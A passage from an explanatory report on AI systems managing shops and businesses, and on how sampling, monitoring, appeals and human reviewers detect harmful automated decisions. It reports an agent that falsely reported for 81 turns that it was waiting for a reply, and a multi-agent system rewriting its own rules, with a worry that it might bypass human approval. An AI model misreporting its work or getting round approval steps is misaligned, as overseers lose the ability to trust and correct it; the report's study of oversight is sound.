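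People therefore raised the question, supplied the fact that changed the answer, approved the result and carried it out. Andon Labs calls its part a nudge, which seems too modest for a prompt about whether the worker was the right fit. Luna had some influence, since it could have kept its first recommendation. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the usual roles were reversed, because Luna had the title of manager while the people around it had the information and the initiative, and so most of the real authority.

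Luna chose whom to interview and hire, given only the original instruction to open a shop. This does not fit The Next Web's conclusion that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt, although the dismissal does.

The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the late arrivals were unexcused and close enough together, the handbook called for a written warning then, with at least 14 shifts still to go. Even Luna's incomplete records would probably have been enough to justify the warning, because their six entries were twice the threshold of three. A few lines of code that counted late arrivals could have flagged the problem without a better model or memory.

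Luna took weeks to act, but the problem stayed hidden for less time than that. Andon Labs' staff had evidently seen the pattern before Luna did, since they had talked to the worker about it several times. They had a reason to wait that an ordinary shop owner wouldn't have, because they were testing whether Luna would act. Petersson said a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier.

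Luna was too lenient, and colleagues and customers suffered for it. One colleague told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

Reports disagree on whether Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, The Star reports. If the replays included the same prompts, they measure how willing a model is to dismiss someone once a person has raised the lateness, but are weak evidence of whether the model would notice it by itself. A model could become more willing to dismiss workers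 without becoming any better at finding its own handbook, which would be worse for them than Luna's leniency. Petersson has a related worry that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

A photograph of the shop's tablet in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December, Luna was running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2. The screen also shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the bank balance, the stronger model has not stopped the losses, but it could equally be another figure, such as sales.

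### Steve-001

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, is trying to turn this into a product. Its founders include Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who sold an earlier AI company, Maluuba, to Microsoft in 2017. In late 2025, Skyfall published a business simulator in which players run an amusement park, and human players did several times better than the leading AI agents. In July 2026, it announced a plan to spend up to $1 million on a small online business and double that business's revenue within six months.

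By November, Skyfall's network of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses that the company had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business, while at another it was 3% below its level at purchase. The third was too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so Steve-001 is at the approval level for those decisions.

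Skyfall supplied these figures itself, about a product it was launching that day. Even if they are accurate, a 127.7% rise could leave an owner worse off, for example if it took a business from $5,000 a month to $11,385 but required an extra $7,000 a month in advertising. The figures also don't show what the previous owners would have achieved over the same months. One business rose sharply and the other fell slightly, which could be due to a capable AI manager, a good purchase, or active human owners.

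The most informative part of Skyfall's account is a failure during a routine website update. A growth agent assigned a task to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back. The agents kept passing the task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. Eventually the system changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disagreements.

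In this case an AI manager corrected itself, which Luna didn't do with the handbook. A loop like this is fairly easy to detect because the same task keeps coming back unfinished. But the remedy needs monitoring, because a system that can rewrite its rules to get past an obstacle may one day treat a human approval step as an obstacle too.

### Who noticed the errors

| Error | Who noticed | How soon | Was it undone? |
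|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs for a café with no stove | Café staff | In the first week | Staff stopped the oven plan |
| Newsroom machine gives its stock away | The journalists doing it | At once | No, the machine went bankrupt |
| Staff rota missing after the opening | Luna | Within a day | Yes, for the afternoon shift |
| No way to pay while Luna was offline | Two customers | At once | Partly, after two weeks and with broken mugs |
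| Handbook not applied to a late worker | Andon Labs' staff | Before Luna did, which took weeks | No, the missed warning came too late |
| Two agents return the same task | Steve-001, according to Skyfall | After repeated exchanges | Yes, with a new rule |

People on the spot caught most of these quickly, which supports the view that harms under gradual handover show up while they are small. But eggs and an unpaid bill are easy to notice, like the unsaleable bottles in Wiener's factory. The table leaves out wrongly rejected applicants because nobody could identify them.

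The number of decisions also affects whether owners notice a problem. If an AI manager makes a serious mistake in one hiring decision out of a hundred, a shop that hires five people has only about a 5% chance of seeing one, and its owners could reasonably conclude that the system hires well. A chain that used the same system for 5,000 decisions would make about fifty such mistakes. Andon Market has dismissed one person, so its case can show that a certain failure is possible but not how common it is.

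Andon Labs was also an unusual observer, because finding failures is its business and brings it publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. An ordinary employer has less reason to look for an AI manager's mistakes and more reason to keep quiet about them. A busy area manager would probably miss an error that Andon Labs missed, and might also miss one that it caught. But an ordinary manager might have acted sooner where the experimenters chose to delay, as with the late worker.

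Andon Labs could also take Luna offline tomorrow and lose little beyond the rent. Its main business does not depend on the shop, and its founders say they run it to find out where current models fail. Stopping would be harder for a chain that had run 400 branches this way for three years, because it would have to find 400 people who could write a staff rota.

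## How long a harmful pattern of decisions stays hidden

The staff of Andon Labs' café noticed the 120 eggs quickly because they had no stove to cook them on. Most harmful decisions look like ordinary ones, and people find them only by checking. How long that takes depends on how many decisions they check and how often they recognise the harm when they check.

### Catching harm by checking a sample

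Suppose a chain has 400 branches, and its AI manager makes 25 decisions a day at each of them about shifts, overtime and holidays. That gives N = 10,000 decisions a day. A share p = 0.1% of them are harmful, say because they cancel a shift that somebody was entitled to. Head office checks a random share s = 2% of all decisions, and a check has a chance c = 0.5 of catching a harm that is there. The first catch then takes on average

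1/(N·p·s·c) = 10 days,

by which time the system has made about 1/(s·c) = 100 harmful decisions.

One wrongly cancelled shift looks like an isolated mistake, so the detection delay continues after the first catch. If head office needs five catches to recognise a pattern, that takes 50 days on average, during which the system makes 500 harmful decisions. A chain has a 5% chance of going the first 30 days without a single catch.

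The number of harmful decisions made before one is caught depends only on s and c. A system that makes a tenth as many errors does less harm per day, but it takes ten times as long to catch one, so about 100 people still lose a shift before that happens.

Starting a gradual handover small helps with detection only if people also check a much larger share of decisions. If the chain tries the system in one branch and still checks 2% of decisions, it first catches a harmful one after 4,000 days, or about eleven years. If the branch manager checks every decision, the first catch comes after 80 days, by which time the system has made two harmful decisions.

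The least certain term is c, partly because tired or trusting reviewers miss things and partly because c varies with the kind of harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents used deliberately faulty tools. The agents pointed out the error 91% of the time when a tool reported it openly, but only 59% of the time when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

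If reviewers never recognise a kind of harm, c is zero for that kind and sampling never finds it, even if they check every decision. A reviewer who asks only whether each cancellation followed the rules will pass all of them, even if the rules always select the same employees. An average value of c can hide this problem. If reviewers always catch half of the harms and never catch the other half, c averages 0.5 and the first catch still comes after about ten days, but the uncaught half can go on for years.

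### What a clean record proves

A random check of decisions can find no harm even when some decisions are harmful. If the true rate of harm is r, the chance that n random cases contain no harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. So if n cases show no harm, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 1,000 cases with no harm found, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

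Samples with no harmful decisions rule out common harms. If 1% of decisions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none only about once in 23,000 times (*SignalCount*, 2026). Such samples are much weaker evidence against rare harms, which can still affect many people when the system makes enough decisions. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

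The chain checks 200 decisions a day, so fifteen clean days give it 3,000 clean checks. The rule then allows a harmful share of up to 0.1%, or ten harmful decisions a day, assuming that checks catch every harm. If a check catches a harmful decision with probability c, the limit after n clean checks is 3/(n·c). That is twenty a day when c is 0.5, and there is no limit when c is zero. The rule also needs a random sample, because clean weekend rotas are little evidence about Tuesdays. It needs a stable rate too, because clean checks from before a software update are little evidence about the system after it.

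### Watching for a gradual rise

A company can also monitor a number that should rise when decisions get worse, such as complaints. A sudden jump is easy to see. For small, lasting rises, companies can use a cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, gives the formula for an upward shift:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h.

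Here xₜ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm threshold. Each week, the monitor takes last week's total and adds the amount by which the new reading exceeds μ + k. A reading below μ + k lowers the total, but never below zero. The allowance keeps the total near zero in normal times, so it takes a sustained rise in the readings to reach h. The best value for k is half the rise the company wants to detect.

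Suppose the chain normally gets ten complaints a week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a random fluctuation) of about three. It sets k at 1.5 and h at 11. After an update, the weekly counts are 13, 12, 15, 11, 14 and 16. No single count would alarm anyone, but the running total goes 1.5, 2, 5.5, 5, 7.5 and 12, so it passes h and triggers the alarm in week six.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, because a run of bad luck would have to last longer to reach it, but a real rise would also take longer to detect. This trade-off can be calculated from Bourazas's thresholds and approximation, with k at half a standard deviation.

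| Average time between false alarms | Average delay, rise of one standard deviation | Average delay, rise of a quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 5 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 200 weeks | 7 weeks | 56 weeks |
| 1,000 weeks | 10 weeks | 148 weeks |

A manager who is tired of false alarms might well choose the bottom row. Detecting a large rise would then take about three weeks longer than with the middle row, and detecting a small one would take nearly two years longer. These figures assume that each week is independent of the last. If complaints in one week make complaints in the next more likely, false alarms become more frequent. In one of Bourazas's examples, the average gap between false alarms falls from 200 readings to 38.

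*KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that predict disease. In 48 test runs with a deliberately introduced shift, doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The average detection delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods, counting only the runs in which the monitor detected the shift. The monitor detected 41 of the 48 shifts at the lower threshold and 38 at the higher one.

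### Harms that the figures miss

All these methods require that somebody can see the harm, or at least a number that moves with it. A company can't see how well the people it rejects would have done, as with the applicants Luna turned down. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had this problem when comparing ways to screen CVs, because the company had measures of quality only for the applicants it had interviewed.

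Suppose hiring software accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 90 of them do well in the job. Of the 900 it rejects, 300 would also have done well. The company sees a success rate of 90%, although the software was right about only 690 of the 1,000 people. If the software starts rejecting more good applicants, a CUSUM chart of new staff's performance may never signal a problem. Lenders have a similar problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for everyone who applies.

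Statistical corrections exist, but a deployer may not meet their assumptions. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can recover exact results only if the recorded facts account for who was selected and every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. A company could create that chance by interviewing a random 2% of the people its software rejects. In the example, that is 18 interviews, about six of them with good candidates. This is easy to justify for a shop job but much harder for a bank loan or a decision about bail.

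Other harms are visible but too small for anyone to pursue. In SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food, official checks count a wrong payment as an error only above a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). The tolerance is sensible for a single case, since chasing every few dollars would waste staff time, but it hides small errors that are repeated across many cases. A fault that underpaid a million households by $50 a month would cost them $50 million a month without adding anything to the official error rate.

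A pattern of decisions can be harmful even when no single decision is wrong. For example, a system may refuse holiday requests only when a branch is short of staff, a reason any manager would accept. Adding up a year of refusals might show that parents lose their August holidays twice as often as everyone else. A reviewer who looks at one request at a time can't detect this harm, however careful she is, so her c is zero.

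A harmful pattern can also stay hidden when it is spread across companies. If 200 employers use the same screening model, each for 1,000 applicants a year, and it makes the same serious mistake once in every thousand cases, about 200 people are wrongly rejected each year. Each employer has only about one of these cases a year, so it has no reason to see a pattern. An applicant who tries elsewhere may face the same model and the same mistake.

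Shared errors also make a second check less effective. If two checks each miss 10% of harms and their errors are unrelated, 1% of harms get past both (10% of 10%). If the second check misses 80% of the harms that the first missed, 8% get past both (80% of 10%). Wang, Wen and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to share errors, so a company should measure this overlap before using one copy to check another.

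Finally, the system may influence the number people use to judge it. This is a familiar problem in hospitals. If a model correctly warns that a patient is at risk, doctors treat the patient, who then stays well, and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) shows that if a monitor of the model's performance ignores the treatment, it can raise too many alarms or too few. Weighting cases by their chance of treatment can correct for this, but someone first has to study how doctors respond to the model.

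AI managers can distort their own measures in similar ways. A scheduling system that predicts that an employee will be unreliable may give him the worst shifts, and if he then resigns, the prediction looks accurate. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals at Andon Market, so a monitor using its records would have missed most of them.

### Appeals, complaints and incident reports

The people affected may notice a harm that no reviewer recognises, so their complaints can reveal it even where c is zero. But few appeals do not prove few errors. If 10,000 refusals lead to 100 appeals, the system may have made 100 mistakes and had every victim appeal, or made 2,000 mistakes and had one victim in twenty appeal.

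American health insurers offer a large example. They often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and patients can appeal a refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers decisions by private plans for people in the public Medicare programme, whether or not software made those decisions. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* reports that the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

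That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million denials would have been reversed on appeal. At the same reversal rate, it would be another 2.9 million, but the true figure is probably lower because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer was wrong at the time, since an appeal may supply a missing document. Even so, the low appeal rate is not good evidence that the denials were right, because most appeals succeed.

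Differences between insurers can also signal a harmful pattern. MedCity News (2026) reports that in the 2025 figures, denial rates among large Medicare Advantage insurers ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. One insurer may refuse too much, or the two may require approval for different treatments. The published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which explanation is right. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* points out that they don't show which services the insurers denied.

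*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find patterns in individual reports. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people subject to the decisions, and flags any group that is overrepresented by more than a chosen factor. If parents are 20% of the staff but send 40% of the complaints about holidays, they are overrepresented by a factor of two.

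Some groups report harm more readily than others, so the test needs an assumption about how large that difference is. Suppose a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members report at most 1.25 times as often per harm as people in general. Then they suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The reports alone are not enough to establish the 1.25 limit, and if the true figure were 1.75, the group might suffer harm no more often than average.

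Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. One version of the test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Somebody first had to know to look for heart inflammation, as doctors' published case studies had suggested.

They also simulated reports from people refused by three large American mortgage lenders in 2019. If everyone reported, the same version of the test needed an average of 519 reports to find a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.2, and 9,977 for a factor of 1.8. A company that gets ten complaints a month would take over four years to collect 519. The test is therefore most useful to a regulator, or to a designer that can pool reports from many deployers.

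Pooling reports could also expose an error that 200 employers each see once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reports can reveal harms that regulators did not think to specify in advance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes existing duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented. It finds that reports in the European Union go to different bodies, with no duty to combine or publish them. It also recommends favoring trends over totals, because under-reporting distorts trends less if it stays about the same over time.

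Better reports could also help researchers measure how long harmful patterns go undetected. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), every reporting framework it compares includes a timeline, but the details vary, and there is no settled way to record uncertain dates.

### Early errors in long-running agents

An AI manager also leaves a record of its messages, plans and actions, where someone could in principle find an error before it harms anybody. To test how much such records contain, Wang, Wen and colleagues collected 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, when it became visible and whether anything in between contradicted it.

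In the main collection, the median error began 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of all failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error, so detection alone would not have been enough.

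In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who read only these status reports would have concluded that the colleague was slow to answer.

Some records were incomplete or misleading. In 44 runs, the record lacked the links between events needed to trace the cause. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in one collection, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25 failures. A company that relied on such labels would have tried to repair the wrong part.

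The study gives stronger evidence that warnings go unused than that they would be easy to use. It includes only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain stray contradictions, and if they do, an alarm for every contradiction would sound constantly. The researchers report checking by hand only the 11 runs in which the model placed the error later than an existing human label did. In the main collection, the model placed the error within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. The tasks were short exercises in test environments, and it is unknown whether an error in a shop that runs for months would stay hidden for a similar share of the time.

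### AI as a detector of administrative mistakes

An AI system could also check people's decisions. Software can read every file, so it could raise s to 100%, which would be too expensive with human reviewers. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs, which gives states a strong reason to catch mistakes before paying benefits.

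The simulation used official audit records from 2024 and compared three ways to direct reviewers. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third, reviewers check the flags in order of risk and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

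Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone worked, risk scores took about seven times as much review time as the combined method at the median.

These results depend on assumptions about an AI system that Chohlas-Wood did not build or test. The assumptions are that it flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. If staff check every flag, the chance of correcting a detectable error is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The formula for sampling puts the first catch after about 1.6 harmful decisions, compared with 100 for the supermarket chain. Part of the cost advantage also comes from assuming that checking a flag takes five minutes, while searching one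 part of a case takes ten and has only a 50% chance of success. The combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures.

For some errors, c remains zero because the file contains nothing for the AI system to flag, as when an applicant doesn't mention a second job. This is why flags alone left Massachusetts above 6%, and the number of jurisdictions they brought below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the system could detect. The official auditors can find undeclared income because they interview the household again and collect new information. Auditing a few random cases can therefore catch harms that checking every file would miss, even though the audit is slower.

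Even these audits miss families that the state wrongly refused, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits. If a new tool led caseworkers to turn away more eligible families, the payment error rate could still fall.

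## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The sampling calculations use an assumed 50% chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful decision will catch it. The real chance depends on what she sees, how long she has and how good she is at the job. A reviewer can also add errors by overruling good decisions.

### One review, step by step

Suppose the supermarket chain's software recommends dismissing a shelf stacker for poor attendance, and an area manager has to approve it. Her screen shows a score and three reasons for the recommendation. He missed shifts because of hospital appointments, but nobody entered those in the system. She can check whether the recommendation fits the data on the screen, but she won't find out about the appointments unless she rings the branch.

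A reviewer with thirty more cases to get through before lunch probably won't phone to check one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put twelve people with experience of marking exams under similar time pressure. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer again, which they later described as inefficient and unachievable. Three of the four groups also wanted their responsibilities defined more clearly. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on certain answers, such as those with full marks or none.

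Overruling the system is usually harder than approving its decisions. The manager can approve with one click, but to overrule she may have to write a reason and defend it to head office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Overruling can also be emotionally difficult. One of the graders in the workshops felt bad about taking away points that a student would otherwise have kept.

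The manager gets little feedback on her decisions, and it is one-sided. If she overrules the system and the employee is late again, she will hear about it. If she approves its recommendation and he leaves, nobody finds out whether he would have improved. Over a year she learns of some of her mistaken overrulings and almost none of her mistaken approvals, so even a conscientious manager would come to approve more.

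### Following wrong advice and missing what has no flag

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows the machine's wrong output, as when a manager approves an unfair dismissal that the system recommended. They call it an error of omission when someone misses a problem the machine did not flag, as when she overlooks a dangerous rota because the system put no warning on it.

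Errors of commission are easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a method that counts the cases in which someone gives the right answer, then sees the machine's wrong answer and switches to it. This separates people who were wrong because of the machine from people who would have been wrong anyway.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a similar design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants in both groups had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong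 at random.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets may also simply have been better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the groups also differed in ways that are harder to adjust for, and one took part in 2022 and the other in 2025.

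The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that distrust was much more common than automation bias. This is less convincing because the public's figure seems to include people who had the right answer, received AI advice that matched it and kept their answer. The figure covers 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind.

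Participants in the experiment could correct an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. This is a serious gap, because leaving out these errors can make a good reviewer look much better than she is. Suppose the chain produces 1,000 rotas a month, 20 of them dangerous, and the system flags 12 of the 20. A manager who reads only flagged rotas and catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them would score 90% on a test of flagged rotas, but she would stop only 54% of all the dangerous rotas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have seen both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring tasks, so there is no reason to expect managers to avoid either.

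More accurate software may make human reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters similarly found that experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than novices with a higher-quality one.

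Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if reviewers become less attentive. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors fall from 2% of decisions to 0.8%. But if an update later pushes the error rate back up to 5% while reviewers are still inattentive and catch only 20%, uncaught errors rise to 4% of decisions, twice the original rate.

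### Overruling too often

A reviewer who distrusts the system can do more damage than one who trusts it too much. Let p be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of good decisions that she overrules by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p·c > (1 − p)·f.

Suppose 50 of the system's 1,000 decisions are wrong (p = 5%) and the reviewer corrects 30 of them (c = 60%). If she also overrules 10% of the 950 good decisions (f = 10%), she creates 95 new errors and leaves 115 in total, compared with 50 from the system alone. She would have to keep f below about 3.2% to reduce the number of errors. The result changes if some errors do more harm than others. If her corrections prevent wrongful dismissals, her mistakes wrongly keep people on, and a wrongful dismissal is ten times as bad, her 30 corrections outweigh her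 95 mistakes by about three to one.

There is good evidence that professionals often overrule AI systems. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

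One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the AIs' advantage, because the researchers trained and tested the software on the same pool of applicants.

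The AI's advice had a weak influence, but it still changed who the professionals chose. They favoured women without AI, lost that preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. So the reviewers did not prevent discrimination, even though they ignored much of the advice and knew what was wrong with it. Their own preferences, such as Italians' preference for Italians, also influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

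Participants sometimes followed the system and sometimes overrode it, with little connection to whether it was right. This suggests that reviewers don't simply defer to a system or correct its errors. However, the choices were artificial, and a real recruiter would know more about the applicants.

### What judges do with risk scores

Judges provide the longest record of professionals working with algorithmic advice. Many American courts use scores that estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another offence or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on these scores and find that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

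The best study is the first randomised field trial, which tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment on a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code, the 70% doesn't prove deference, because many cases are clear. The lack of an overall effect is stronger evidence. Another analysis by the same researchers found that relying on the score alone would have led to more mistakes than relying on the judges alone, because the score recommended cash bail too often. The judges were therefore probably right to overrule it in some cases.

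Three of the studies in the review found that judges often overruled the algorithm, and one of them, on sentencing in Virginia, found that the algorithm's influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not rely too heavily on the scores. With Claude Code, by contrast, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

The difference may come from the kind of work the reviewers do. A judge hears the case, reads the file and would have to decide even without a score. The scores are also simple. Most come from older statistical formulas that use a handful of factors, such as age and criminal record. The area manager with thirty dismissals is more like the coding testers, since she sees little except what the system shows her and her job is to say yes or no.

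Judges also differ a great deal in how well they overrule algorithms. In a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and two co-authors, some did better than the algorithm. These judges seem to have picked out useful facts that the score left out. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose case had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse also had extra information, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. An employer who looked only at how often its managers overrule the system could not tell which managers do it well.

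### When review adds something

The most encouraging evidence on hiring comes from Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter saw a list of candidates an AI had chosen from more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could use or skip the list, then search the database by hand. The site hid names, photographs and gender.

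The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often qualified women and qualified men were selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's candidates first and then searched for more.

Recruiters decided when to use the AI's list, partly according to how hard the vacancy looked. Because Jobindex did not assign the vacancies at random, the easier or more balanced occupations may have ended up in one group. One of the two authors also works for the company. Fairness is only one part of a list's quality, and Jobindex can't fully assess the rest because it doesn't know who got the job.

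Still, the Danish recruiters had a different task from the professionals in Italy and Germany. They could add people the AI had left out, whereas a reviewer who can only accept or reject a shortlist never sees the good candidates missing from it. Searching beyond the shortlist lets reviewers catch these omissions, but it takes time, and the Danish recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy.

Credit officers may help in a similar way. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes in a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous applications. This suggests sending reviewers the cases where a phone call or a missing document could change the decision.

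### How reviewers lose skill

The area manager can judge rotas because she used to write them. She knows that two new starters shouldn't close the shop together, although no rule forbids it. Without practice, she may slowly lose that knowledge, and her replacement may never gain it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after.

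Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations, and afterwards they found one in 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the drop as 6%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

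| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last stages, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. And three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

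The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI makes doctors worse. The Polish result may reflect a change in habit rather than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when there are no boxes, and this habit could fade within weeks.

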